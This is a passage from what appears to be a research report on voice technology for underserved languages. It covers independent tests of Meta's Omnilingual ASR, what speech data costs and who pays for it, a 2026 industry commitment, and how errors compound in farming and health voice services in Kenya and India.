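Three teams outside Meta published tests of Omnilingual ASR on unscripted speech in the first half of 2026. Olufemi and colleagues used spoken picture descriptions from Google's WAXAL collection. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) combined conversational recordings with podcasts and interviews, and tested the improved CTC models that Meta released in December 2025. Bhogale and colleagues recorded conversations between pairs of people on their own phones across India, and counted any legitimate spelling as correct.

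| Test | Languages | Meta model (7 billion parameters) | Average word error rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olufemi and colleagues | 19 African | LLM-ASR | 52.3% | Malagasy, 21.8% | Wolaytta, 85.2% |
| Awobade and colleagues | 14 African | CTC, second version | 32.2% | Swahili, 7.8% | Fulani, 55.7% |
| Bhogale and colleagues | 15 Indian | LLM-ASR | 35.7% | Hindi, 13.7% | Odia, 72.6% |

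The three averages are not comparable, because the languages, recordings and scoring rules differ. The spread within each test is more informative. The model is probably accurate enough in Swahili or Hindi for a developer to build on, but it gets most words wrong in Wolaytta, spoken in Ethiopia, even though Meta lists all of these languages as supported. In the Indian test, only Hindi and Urdu had error rates under 20%. Hausa is worrying because Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe it in community clinics, while Awobade and colleagues measured a word error rate of 50% with the largest CTC model. They did not test LLM-ASR, which may do better.

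Some of the good results may also overstate the model's accuracy. In Swahili and Kinyarwanda, its error rate was unexpectedly lower on unscripted speech than on read speech. Awobade and colleagues suspect that their test data overlaps with the training data. This is plausible because their test draws on African Next Voices, a large collection of African speech that Meta also used for training.

Unscripted speech is not always harder in the other tests either. Olufemi and colleagues also had recordings of people reading aloud in six of their languages. LLM-ASR made fewer errors on the read speech in four of them, but more in Luganda and Oromo. The difference was particularly large in Lingala, where the error rate was 12% on read speech and 35% on unscripted speech.

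The same team found that Omnilingual ASR and the older MMS had the same average word error rate, 47.8%, across 16 African languages that both cover, although the version of MMS tested has only a billion parameters. Omnilingual ASR's advantage in this test was that it covered three more languages.

Models built for one region often do better than either. On the Indian phone conversations, IndicConformer, an open model for India's 22 officially listed languages, had an average error rate of 19.0%, against 35.7% for Meta's largest model. The researchers had used IndicConformer to draft the reference transcripts in four languages, which may have helped it there, but its average is still nearly 14 points lower when those four are excluded. Meta's model did better in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which are not on the official list. Perhaps the best argument for a model with very wide coverage is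 that it gives some service to languages that regional developers have passed over.

Some closed models were more accurate still. Sarvam Audio, from an Indian company, averaged about 14% on the phone conversations. In Africa, Sahara-v2 averaged 23.8%, but employees of its maker, Intron Health, ran that test. They screened the recordings by checking those that their best-performing model had got badly wrong, which could favour that model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also closed, was level with Meta's model at 32.1%.

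### Adding a language from ten examples

For languages beyond the 1,600, Meta released a separate model. A user supplies up to ten short recordings with transcripts, and the model transcribes new speech in the same language without retraining. According to the project's *model specifications*, each recording can last up to 30 seconds, so the maximum is five minutes of speech. Meta trained the model by repeatedly giving it several transcribed recordings in one language and having it transcribe another recording in that language.

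Keren and colleagues tested the method on 32 languages that they had kept out of training. With ten examples, the average character error rate was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for a CTC model without examples. For German, one of the 32, LLM-ASR without examples transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" as "vas komt als nekstes", which sounds right when read aloud. With examples it spelled every word correctly, so at least in this case, much of what the examples supplied was the spelling.

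Results on everyday speech were weaker. Olufemi and colleagues gave the model ten examples in each of seven African languages, and on average it still got half the words wrong. Models fine-tuned on full training sets in those languages got 31% wrong. The encoder's pretraining data included all seven languages, so the model might do worse on a language missing from that data.

Ten examples could still be useful for making a rough transcript that a speaker then corrects, or for searching an archive of recordings for a topic, but they are not enough for a service that acts on what a caller says. The paper presents the method as a way for communities to add their own languages without high-end computing, but the model that does this is one of the largest in the family and needs a powerful graphics card.

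### What a few hours, or a few thousand, can do

Fine-tuning takes more speech and some technical skill, but it works much better. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned models on 11 languages, using five to ten hours of transcribed audio for each. In Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, the smallest CTC model's character error rate fell from 19.2% to 5.5%, about the same as the largest LLM-ASR model's. The training took an hour on 32 graphics processors. The gain was much smaller in Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, where the error rate only fell from 33.5% to 32.5%.

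Using 25 to 200 hours of speech per language, Olufemi and colleagues cut the word error rate from 85% to 37% for Wolaytta and from 32% to 11% for Luganda. Only Luganda and Malagasy fell below 20%. The team concludes that error rates are still too high for uses such as healthcare without further validation.

Since one shared model has to divide its capacity among all its languages, some developers now train a separate model for each. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, fine-tuned Whisper separately for 102 languages and released every model. The median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%, and their models were the most accurate open systems in 27 languages. All the training and test speech came from FLEURS and Common Voice, so these results provide little evidence of how well the models work on phone calls. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) instead uses one model for 65 Indian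 languages and dialects, many of which had no public recogniser before.

*Monsoon* (Banga, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the type of recording matters as much as the amount. The team trained a mid-sized version of Whisper on about 3,500 hours of unscripted conversation in each of several Indian languages. They tested it on two other collections of conversation, one made by a separate team and the other, the phone recordings of Bhogale and colleagues, made largely by the same people as *Monsoon*. Its word error rate was below 17% on both collections in every language tested, while the same version of Whisper, trained by others on public and largely read speech, stayed above 32%. On read speech, the two models performed about equally. The scoring ignored differences in wording that didn't change the meaning, so these rates are lower than ordinary word error rates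 would be.

The authors work for Voice Arena, which collected the data, and they offer outsiders a ten-hour sample of each language. Their method is also far beyond the means of most language communities. Going from 1,000 hours of speech to the full collection cut errors on conversation by 11–14%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

### The missing parts of a voice service

**Speech synthesis.** Open speech synthesis also covers many languages, but its quality is uneven. MMS includes synthetic voices for over a thousand languages, and a newer model, OmniVoice, supports more than 600, according to *LuxSQA* (2026), a study of spoken question answering in Luxembourgish. Both totals are below the 1,600 languages covered by open speech recognition, so a service could recognise what some callers say but have no synthetic voice to answer them with.

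*OpenBibleTTS* (2026) compared text-to-speech systems in 37 underrepresented languages. Listeners gave Google's closed Gemini-TTS the highest ratings in most of the languages they judged. Open models trained on Bible recordings in a single language were the easiest to understand, and listeners preferred them in several African languages. But open systems trained from scratch got much worse on text unlike the Bible, so they may not clearly read practical information such as the dose of a medicine.

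**A language model that works in the caller's language.** Even a perfect transcript in Wolaytta is of little use if the language model behind the service works poorly in Wolaytta. Keren and colleagues note that progress in adapting language models has so far mainly benefited high-resource languages. A service can instead translate the caller's speech into English, have the language model answer in English, and translate the answer back. The team adapted LLM-ASR for the first step, and it averaged 20.8 across 101 languages on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. By the usual rule of thumb, a score in the low twenties means the gist is clear but the errors are serious. Translating the reply back can add more errors.

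The most accurate models are the hardest to run. The largest LLM-ASR model needs about 17 gigabytes of graphics card memory, while the smallest CTC model needs about two, according to the project's page on *ctc models*. Olufemi and colleagues timed the smallest versions of both models on a single thread of a server processor, without a graphics card. The CTC model transcribed 30 seconds of speech in about eight seconds. The LLM-ASR model took over two minutes, longer than most callers would wait, and used more than three times as much memory. After fine-tuning, the CTC model's word error rate was only 3.5 points higher, so it is probably the better choice for a clinic or radio station with an ordinary computer.

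**A standard spelling.** Omnilingual ASR covers only languages with an established writing system, but inconsistent spelling was still one of the most frequent problems in the commissioned transcripts. A model trained on several spellings of a word has no consistent spelling to learn, and a language model or search tool may then treat the variants as different words. Spelling does not explain every bad result. In Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, every fine-tuned model that Olufemi and colleagues tested got at least 69% of words wrong. Treating certain special vowel letters as equivalent to plain ones lowered the error rate by 10 to 13 points, but it remained near 60%.

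Nobody knows exactly how many languages open models cannot support for this reason. ScriptSource, a reference site on writing systems, lists 2,586 languages whose scripts it has too little information about. Some may have a spelling that their speakers use every day but no one has yet documented.

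## Why do some languages go without, and what has it taken to add one?

Languages go without voice technology largely because nobody has had enough reason to pay for it. Companies earn little from customers who have little to spend, governments seldom fund languages they don't use themselves, and researchers gain few citations by covering more languages. Scarce recordings and a lack of standard spelling are also obstacles, but both result partly from past decisions about schooling and public spending. Recent projects have added languages using tens or hundreds of hours of transcribed speech for each, which cost about $345 an hour in the best-documented case. The resulting speech recognisers range from good to unusable.

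### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Speakers have little money | Support follows the wealth of a language's speakers more closely than their number |
| The language lacks official status and a place in schools | Small official languages do better than large unofficial ones, and few people can transcribe the unofficial ones |
| Recordings are scarce | Accuracy improves quickly once someone pays for recordings |
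| Spelling and dialects vary | Accuracy stays poor even after someone has collected speech |
| Research rewards work on English | Covering more languages brings researchers no extra recognition |

A language can lack voice technology for more than one reason. People who collect speech usually cite a scarcity of data. CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages*, for example, attributes the lack of voice technology for four billion people to missing data. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why nobody recorded the data.

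A region's wealth may not give companies a reason to support its languages, because a company gains from adding a language only if it wins customers it could not otherwise reach. Most speakers of California's indigenous languages also speak English, so a company may see no reason to support those languages even though the state is rich. This is consistent with the lack of models for those languages, but it doesn't explain why Breton has as many models as Igbo, since nearly all Breton speakers know French. Someone other than a profit-seeking company probably made many of the Breton models.

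### Wealth and speaker numbers

In the best-known test of these explanations, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, 2021) searched an archive of more than 60,000 papers on language processing for the names of languages. They then compared how well a language's number of speakers and the size of those speakers' economy predicted how many papers dealt with it.

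Researchers estimated the size of each language's economy by assigning it a share of its country's gross domestic product equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they assigned Nahuatl the same share of Mexico's economy.

Many languages have no papers at all, so the statistical model has two parts, one for the chance that a language has none and one for the expected number otherwise. Each part could use GDP, speaker numbers or neither, which gives nine versions. The team scored each version on how well it predicted languages that were left out when fitting it. The version with GDP in both parts scored best, 70 units of log probability higher than the version with speaker numbers in both parts, with a standard error of 13.

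This is good evidence that wealth predicts research better than population does, but it doesn't show that purchasing power is the reason. Rich countries also have more universities, larger research budgets and longer schooling, any of which could produce more papers. None of the nine versions combined GDP and speaker numbers in the same part, so the comparison doesn't show what each adds to the other. The GDP measure also uses the average Mexican income for Nahuatl speakers. Within a single country it ranks languages as speaker numbers do, so it can't explain why a government language does better than the country's other languages.

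Blasi and colleagues compared papers from the same conference and year and found neither a citation benefit nor a penalty for covering more languages. But each extra language takes work, and researchers who get no credit for it have a reason to stop at English. Many papers don't name the language they study, which usually means it is English.

### Neglect or cost?

Cunningham and colleagues object to the term "low-resource" because it makes the result of political choices sound like a natural condition. They argue that the languages it describes "have been made resource-poor". In their account, colonial governments imposed English, French, Spanish and Portuguese on people who spoke other languages. The colonial languages then dominated administration and publishing, which later supplied most of the material for training speech software.

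They also cite Blasi and colleagues for the claim that performance depends on socioeconomic power, not linguistic complexity. The 2021 study doesn't support the second half of that claim. Its GDP analysis concerns the number of papers, not accuracy, and Blasi and colleagues note that grammar and sound systems do affect how well language technology works.

Some languages go without voice technology because speech data is expensive and money is limited. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, argue that most speech recognisers need several hundred hours of speech to be practical, and that collecting it from people is "prohibitively costly" for many unsupported languages. They favour more investment, but point out that the same money could pay for other things. A health charity may help speakers of an unsupported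 language more by buying vaccines than by paying for recordings.

Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali, suggests that both sides are partly right. According to *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, correcting a machine's draft in Bambara took 30 hours per hour of audio in a supervised office and 36 at home, where power cuts and poor connections slowed the transcribers down. Professional transcribers of English take three to six hours for each hour of audio.

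All nine transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Malian schools teach in French, and people can seldom study Bambara formally before university. The high cost of transcription is therefore partly the result of a schooling policy that began under colonial rule, and a grant for recordings does not train people to write the language quickly.

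### State support in Iceland and India

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, many of whom speak English well, so a global company has little to gain from supporting Icelandic. In 2019 the Icelandic government began a five-year language-technology programme, which produced openly licensed recordings, speech recognisers and synthetic voices. Neither Icelandic nor Welsh would rank high by number of speakers, but both are spoken in countries wealthy enough to fund this work through taxes rather than rely on sales.

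India shows how much official status can matter within one country. The government runs a language-technology programme called Bhashini. AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, built the IndicConformer speech recogniser for the 22 officially listed languages. The list includes Sanskrit, which about 25,000 people gave as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, but not Bhojpuri, which about 50 million did. GDP per head can't explain that choice, since the developers were working in the same national economy whichever languages they covered.

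Project Vaani in India chooses its speakers by place. The Google-funded project aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio across every district of the country (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). Sampling by district should pick up dialects and languages that a list of official languages would miss.

### Volunteers in Rwanda

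Kinyarwanda, which nearly all of Rwanda's 14 million people speak, became one of the largest languages on Common Voice, where volunteers record themselves reading sentences. Anyone may reuse the recordings, because Common Voice releases them under CC0, a licence that waives the owner's rights. *Large vocabulary speech recognition for languages of Africa* (2022), a Google paper, puts the Kinyarwanda collection at around 2,000 hours. Google trained its speech recognition model on about 1,000 of them and tested it on 300. It left out the rest because of problems matching the audio to the text.

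Other African languages have far less. *Voice of a Continent* (Elmadany et al., 2025) describes a collection with 1,354 hours of Kinyarwanda but only 107 of Swahili, which has several times as many speakers and is an official language in several countries. Wealth, population, and official status would not predict that Kinyarwanda has more.

Local organisation is a more likely reason. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, led the recording drive for Kinyarwanda and later collected speech in nine languages for Google's WAXAL. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice Receives $3.4 Million Investment* describes a later grant to expand the Swahili collection and recruit more volunteers in East Africa. Even a collection that relies on volunteers needs paid staff to find them, write sentences and check recordings.

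### Paid collections across Africa

Two recent projects paid for speech recordings on a larger scale. African Next Voices, a network of African universities and organisations, recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*. It released the recordings as open data in September 2025, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Three of the network's leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), write that the team had by then worked on the problem for two years and that Meta had also contributed funding.

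The South African part has about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages, under a licence that allows any use that credits the creators. To make it, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025, *Swivuriso*) recruited some 2,350 speakers, checked their identities to prevent fraud, and paid each to record about an hour at home. Some of the speech is read from farming magazines, government newsletters and similar sources.

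For the rest, teams of native speakers each wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in their language, and speakers answered them. The teams learned to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" because without "and why" the question would get a one-word answer. Five languages have about 500 hours each, and Tshivenda and isiNdebele have about 250.

The WAXAL speech collection project ran from January 2021 to March 2024. Google Research worked with universities and companies in Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya, which led the collection and kept ownership of the recordings but agreed to an open licence. More than 5,000 people described pictures in 19 languages. Published totals for the transcribed speech vary between versions, and the largest is about 2,340 hours.

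A project can announce several times as many hours of speech as developers can use to train a recogniser in the usual way.

| Collection | Hours recorded | Hours with usable human-checked text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda on Common Voice, as used by Google | about 2,000 | about 1,300 | 65% |
| Bambara, added to African Next Voices | 612 | 159 | 26% |
| WAXAL, 19 languages | about 14,100 | about 2,340 | 17% |

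The remaining hours still have some value, since developers can use untranscribed speech for pretraining. In the Bambara collection, about 190 of the missing hours were silence or inaudible speech, and a machine transcribed most of the others without human correction.

Open data can also be awkward to use. The regional teams in African Next Voices host their recordings separately, so Awobade and colleagues had to gather them before running their test. Some collections lacked a standard set of test recordings. After checking suspicious samples from African Next Voices and WAXAL by ear, the researchers kept about 90%.

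### What the hours bought

Training on the WAXAL recordings improved accuracy in most languages, but by very different amounts. Olufemi and colleagues more than halved the error rate in Wolaytta but made no gain in Lingala, because Meta's older MMS model was already slightly more accurate there than any model trained on the recordings. Scarce data was evidently the main problem in Wolaytta, but not in Ikposo, where most words were still wrong after training.

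The same team found that a single model trained on all 19 languages made, on average, only about one more error per hundred words than 19 separate models. A small organisation could therefore maintain one recogniser for a whole region, at a lower cost than running one for each language.

Google Research also tried to measure how much meaning survives the errors. A fine-tuned version of its Gemma model got 43% of words wrong on average. A second Google model scored the transcripts 0.74 out of 1 for preserving the meaning. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic also scored 99 of the transcripts, and their scores correlated with the second model's at 0.71. That is reasonable agreement, but it was checked in only two of the 19 languages. An average can also hide serious mistakes. One Akan speaker described some women standing, and the transcript placed them at a shop counter instead.

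The Bambara results show the effect of choosing clean recordings. Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, trained a recogniser on 98 hours of corrected speech. Its word error rate fell from 43% to 29% on similar recordings, but only from 41% to 36% on a small set that included street interviews and radio. Native speakers judged an earlier model, trained on everyday speech, slightly more robust on the second set despite its higher error rate.

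African Next Voices had asked for uniform recordings, so the team had kept accents similar and discouraged speakers from mixing in French, though Malians normally do this. The improved recogniser also produced drafts that needed fewer corrections. Transcribers got through 45 hours of audio in about 800 hours, or roughly 18 hours of work per hour of speech, half of what they had needed before.

### The price of an hour

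The clearest figures come from NaijaVoices, a collection of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Its creators put the full cost at more than $600,000. DeRenzi and colleagues assume that each language took a third of the money:

$600,000 ÷ 3 = $200,000 for Hausa

$200,000 ÷ 579 hours ≈ $345 an hour

This figure is a minimum because of the words "more than", and the equal split is a guess. Dividing the African Next Voices grant by its 9,000 hours gives a lower figure of $244 per hour, but that doesn't account for Meta's contribution or any hours that developers can't use.

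NaijaVoices speakers mostly read prepared sentences, which saves the cost of transcription. For unscripted speech, the cost depends on wages as well as hours of work. American firms charge $90 to $180 to transcribe an hour of English. At a hypothetical wage of $4 an hour, the 36 hours of work needed to transcribe an hour of Bambara would cost a similar amount, $144. The number of people who can do the work may be a tighter limit than cost. The ten Bambara transcribers together finished about two hours of audio a day, so 500 hours would take them most of a year.

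In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained Kinyarwanda speech recognisers on increasing amounts of speech to measure how much additional hours help. The last column below applies the Hausa price to their results only as an illustration, since the speech came from a different project.

| Hours of Kinyarwanda speech | Word error rate | Cost at $345 an hour |
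|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | $0 |
| 1 | 47.6% | $345 |
| 50 | 12.5% | $17,250 |
| 200 | 9.8% | $69,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | $345,000 |

Most of the improvement comes within the first 50 hours. Going from 50 to 200 hours costs about $19,000 per percentage point, and going from 200 to 1,000 costs about $127,000. On these figures, a funder with $345,000 would do more good by collecting 200 hours in each of five languages than 1,000 hours in one.

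Kinyarwanda may be an unusually favourable case, though, since only two of the 19 WAXAL languages fell below a 20% error rate with similar amounts of speech.

The same price can be used to check the claim that human recordings are prohibitively costly. Collecting 200 hours in each of the roughly 3,000 languages with an established writing system would cost about $207 million, a large sum for a charity but a small one for the technology industry. The true total would probably be several times higher, because languages with few literate speakers are slower to transcribe and some communities are hard to reach. Some communities would also refuse to take part.

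Cost is a stronger objection when small languages are considered individually. At $69,000 per language, the recordings cost about seven cents per person in a community of a million, but $69 per person in a community of a thousand.

Synthetic speech might reduce the cost. DeRenzi and colleagues had a language model write sentences and a synthetic voice read them. Excluding set-up, this cost less than 1% as much as human recordings, which they propose it should supplement. The method requires a language model and a synthetic voice that already work in the language, so it is least useful for languages with the least support. Recognisers trained heavily on such speech may also do badly with real speakers, according to the Bambara transcription study.

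### Why markets pay for too little open speech data

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Openly licensed recordings fit this definition. A clinic in Kano and a bank in Lagos can train speech models on the same Hausa recordings, even if neither paid for them.

Suppose 200 hours of recordings in a language cost $69,000, and ten developers would each earn an extra $15,000 by using them. Together they would gain $150,000, more than twice the cost, but any one of them would lose $54,000 by paying alone. So each does better waiting for another to pay. A grant solves this problem, provided the recordings are open.

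A company could instead keep its recordings private and sell access, as the *Monsoon* recogniser's makers do with their recordings of Indian conversations. This can pay for data in widely spoken languages, but it shuts out developers who can't afford the fee, even though giving them access would cost almost nothing.

Poverty causes a different problem. If ten developers would each earn only $3,000, their combined $30,000 would not cover the $69,000 cost of the recordings, even if they cooperated perfectly. The recordings might still be worth far more than that to farmers who could save a crop with the resulting advice but have little money to pay for it. Opening the data does not give farmers that money, so someone also has to subsidise the service itself.

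Companies fund some open data. Google funded WAXAL, and Meta supported African Next Voices. Meta's money also helped over 170 language communities join Common Voice, as Keren and colleagues report. This funding makes sense for a firm that earns money from products built on the data or values the goodwill. But the firms choose the languages, and they can stop funding them when their priorities change.

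Announcements by large companies may also discourage other investors. Okolo and Tano (2024) argue in *Closing the gap* that investment in small, community-focused developers has fallen because investors wrongly believe that big companies' multilingual products have made these developers redundant. They offer little evidence of the decline, but the mechanism is plausible because a long list of supported languages is easier to see than a 50% error rate. They also warn that open licences let companies profit from recordings without giving anything back to the speakers, which is one reason some communities, including a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, prefer restrictive licences.

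### The joint commitment of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, sixty organisations signed the commitment to make AI usable for 3.4 billion people in their own languages within five years. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, along with Bhashini, AI4Bharat, Digital Umuganda, the World Bank and Senegal's telecommunications ministry. Meta is not on the list, although it made the open speech model with the widest coverage and helped pay for African Next Voices.

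The Gates Foundation, which convened the group, sets out four areas of work:

- shared language data under open licences
- benchmarks that measure progress towards the goal
- models and applications that any developer can use
- safe delivery that protects privacy, consent and communities' control of their data

The signatories describe the world's languages as a public good and say that "the barrier is no longer the technology". The results in Wolaytta support that claim, but the results in Ikposo and the many languages without a standard spelling count against it. Their other claim, that access to electricity, internet connections and cheap devices also limits who can benefit, is better supported.

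The goal counts people, which affects the languages that signatories have most reason to choose. Blasi and colleagues offer a formula that makes the choice explicit. They measure how well technology meets the world's needs as

M = Σ d × u, where d = n^τ / Σ n^τ

Here u is how well the technology works in a language, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of speakers. The exponent τ sets how much speaker numbers matter. At τ = 1 every person counts equally, and at τ = 0 every language does. If one language has 80 million speakers and another has 800,000, the same improvement in u counts 100 times as much in the larger language at τ = 1, ten times as much at τ = 0.5, and the same amount at τ = 0. A target of 3.4 billion people corresponds to τ = 1, so the coalition could come close to it while leaving out thousands of small languages.

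The commitment is for AI to work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", but it includes no sum of money, list of languages or maximum error rate. The standard is sensible, but each task needs a test before anyone can say whether the coalition has met it. The week before, the Gates Foundation had promised $1 billion for AI in health, education and farming, but that money is not reserved for language data.

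The signatories have also not settled how to run the coalition, and the Gates Foundation announced that they would develop its structure and governance over the following year. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Pollard that a secretariat would track what each signatory had promised, and that the foundation might nudge partners to fill the larger gaps. Nothing in the announcement lets the secretariat penalise a member that does too little. The public-good problem could therefore return inside the coalition, with each member waiting for others to pay for the less profitable languages.

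One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), has asked developers to test their systems in low-resource languages and funders to treat language support as basic infrastructure. By early December 2026, the coalition did not appear to have published a governance plan, a budget or any results.

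## What happens when a voice service does not know the caller's language?

The service may offer no option in the caller's language, switch to English, or transcribe the speech wrongly and answer a different question. Callers who notice a problem often try to speak differently. A wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal, because the caller gets no sign that the speech was transcribed wrongly. Transcription errors also occur in supported languages. In a test on Indian farmers' recordings, even the most accurate recogniser for each language produced between 12% and 22% unusable transcripts.

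### From refusal to a wrong answer

A caller who speaks only Gikuyu (also spelled Kikuyu) can't use a Kenyan phone line that offers only Swahili and English. The call ends before any software transcribes a word, so it has no word error rate. A tester could count every word as missing and score the call as a 100% error rate, but a transcript with every word wrong would get the same score. The wrong transcript could lead to bad advice about a pesticide, while a caller who is turned away at least knows to look for help elsewhere.

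Leaving refusals out of the error rate can make a service look better than it is. Suppose a line gets 700 calls in Swahili and 300 in Gikuyu, all equally long, and its Swahili recogniser has a word error rate of 10%. If the Gikuyu speakers hang up at the menu, the service's overall error rate is 10%. If the operator then adds a Gikuyu recogniser with a 40% error rate, the overall rate rises to 19%, although the service now helps more people.

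Counting successful calls avoids this problem. If 90% of the Swahili speakers get a usable answer, the success rate across all 1,000 calls is 63%. If half of the Gikuyu speakers also get one, the rate rises to 78%. Cunningham and colleagues recommend that auditors record refusals and abandoned calls alongside word error rate. These counts still miss people who never call because they know the line doesn't offer their language.

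Some services switch to English when they do not support the caller's language. Callers who speak some English can continue, though perhaps not well enough to describe a symptom, while those who speak none are effectively refused service.

Other software produces a transcript even when it does not support the caller's language. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, does not support Odia, a language of eastern India. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested Whisper on farmers' questions in Odia and found a word error rate of 126%. A language model can still write a fluent reply to such a transcript. The farmer then gets a confident answer to a question they did not ask (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026, *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*).

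Cunningham and colleagues group the harms of speech recognition under three headings. Misrecognition covers wrong transcripts and outright refusals. Misalignment means the service gets the words right but misses the speaker's meaning. Hindi, for example, has a respectful "you" (*aap*) and a familiar one (*tum*), and a service that treats them as the same word loses the respect the speaker intended. A Twi speaker in Ghana may use the phrase "wo maame awo wo" as praise, but a literal translation can sound like an insult. Word error rate would not reveal either problem. Mistrust, the third heading, leads people to give up on a service they feel was not made for them.

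### A bean farmer's question in Swahili

Even in a supported language, a spoken question goes through many steps before the caller hears a reply. The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) was a project to build farming advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation funded it, and the German development agency GIZ ran it with support from CLEAR Global. Five groups of companies, nonprofits and research institutes built the services between late 2023 and early 2025.

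*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a service would handle a question from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. The rains are late, and she wants to know when to plant.

1. She rings the service, hears a short introduction and asks her question in Swahili.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into Swahili text.
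3. Translation software turns the text into English, the language in which most of the services look up and write their advice.
4. Another program identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast from an outside provider.
5. A language model finds planting advice that fits the forecast in a collection of farming guides and writes an answer in English.
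6. Translation software turns the answer into Swahili.
7. Speech synthesis software reads it aloud, and she hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

Even this successful call may depend on the farmer speaking Swahili as a second language, since the main local language of Embu County is Embu, a close relative of Gikuyu.

A caller who hears several seconds of silence may think the line has dropped. All the AIEP services struggled to keep the delay consistently below five seconds. The teams were unsure how much of the delay came from the software, which runs at least four models in turn, and how much came from the network. One group cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from what must have been about four minutes to just under 10 seconds, by using servers in the same country and sending smaller audio files.

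Using one language model to both translate and answer would remove some steps. According to Collis and colleagues, the best models can already do this in Swahili and Hindi, but language models still perform poorly in languages with very little data. Speakers of those languages may therefore have to wait longer for a less accurate answer.

### Why the services left out Gikuyu and Bhojpuri

The AIEP teams found it fairly easy to offer English, Swahili and Hindi. Some of the necessary software existed for Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, but the parts did not work well enough together for the teams to offer those languages.

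Speech recognition alone was not the main obstacle for Gikuyu. Digital Green, Karya and Gooey.ai collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 of those hours. They used this speech to fine-tune Meta's MMS model. Collis and colleagues describe the result as very good and the best Gikuyu recogniser available at the time.

The results were much worse when the team passed the transcripts to translation software. A language model scored the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 1 (perfect meaning and grammar), where 0.4 meant that some of the original meaning survived. Collis and colleagues suggest that the accent marks in Gikuyu caused the drop. Some transcripts had a short line in place of the tilde in ĩ and ũ, and some models added extra lines. Native speakers can work out which word is meant, but the translation software produced substantially different English depending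 on the marks.

If the marks are the cause, a simple program may be a better remedy than more recordings. It could convert each transcript to the spelling that the translation software needs, provided the recogniser puts its marks on the right vowels. But the team's explanation is tentative, and the translation software may simply be weak in Gikuyu. Collis and colleagues report no separate test for Bhojpuri, and explain only in general terms that the parts are hard to combine in languages with little data or no standard spelling.

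Farming words caused similar problems in Hindi, which has far better software. Some farmers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum", which the software transcribed as *machchharon*. The translation software translated that as "mosquitoes", so the service searched its farming guides for the wrong topic. Translation software from Google and Bhashini also confused some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice with the word for money.

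### Do errors multiply?

A simple calculation suggests that small error rates at each step can add up to a large one. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For four steps (recognition, translation, language model and synthesis):

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

If each of a service's four steps works 95% of the time, the service would succeed on about 81% of calls, and at 85% per step it would succeed on about 52%. Translating the answer back into the caller's language adds a fifth step, which lowers these figures to 77% and 44%.

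Failures are probably not independent, because a noisy recording can cause errors at several steps. If the same 5% of calls failed at all four steps, 95% of calls would succeed, but if no call failed at more than one step, only 80% would. The calculation also assumes that later steps never repair earlier mistakes.

*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) shows that later steps can correct some mistakes. FormBharo, Hindi for "fill the form", is a phone service that enrols low-income mothers in a health programme. The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN is piloting it in rural Maharashtra, where many of the intended users cannot read a paper form.

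One language model extracts the answers from a transcript of the caller's speech. Fixed rules then check, for example, that a phone number has ten digits and that a child's date of birth is in the past. The rules also determine the next question, so that only pregnant callers are asked how far along they are. A second language model writes the question, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud.

If an answer fails the checks, the service repeats the question. After a few failures, it skips some questions but ends the call on others, such as the one about the caller's district. A woman can therefore be unable to enrol because the software cannot recognise the name of her district, even though it supports her language.

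The team tested the system on 960 simulated calls. They invented five callers, wrote 48 scripts for each, and had five Hindi-speaking women record the answers. The women recorded each answer four times: in good conditions, with background noise, at a different distance from the microphone, and at a different speed. The team then combined three speech recognisers with 11 language models and measured the share of form fields that were correct at the end of each call.

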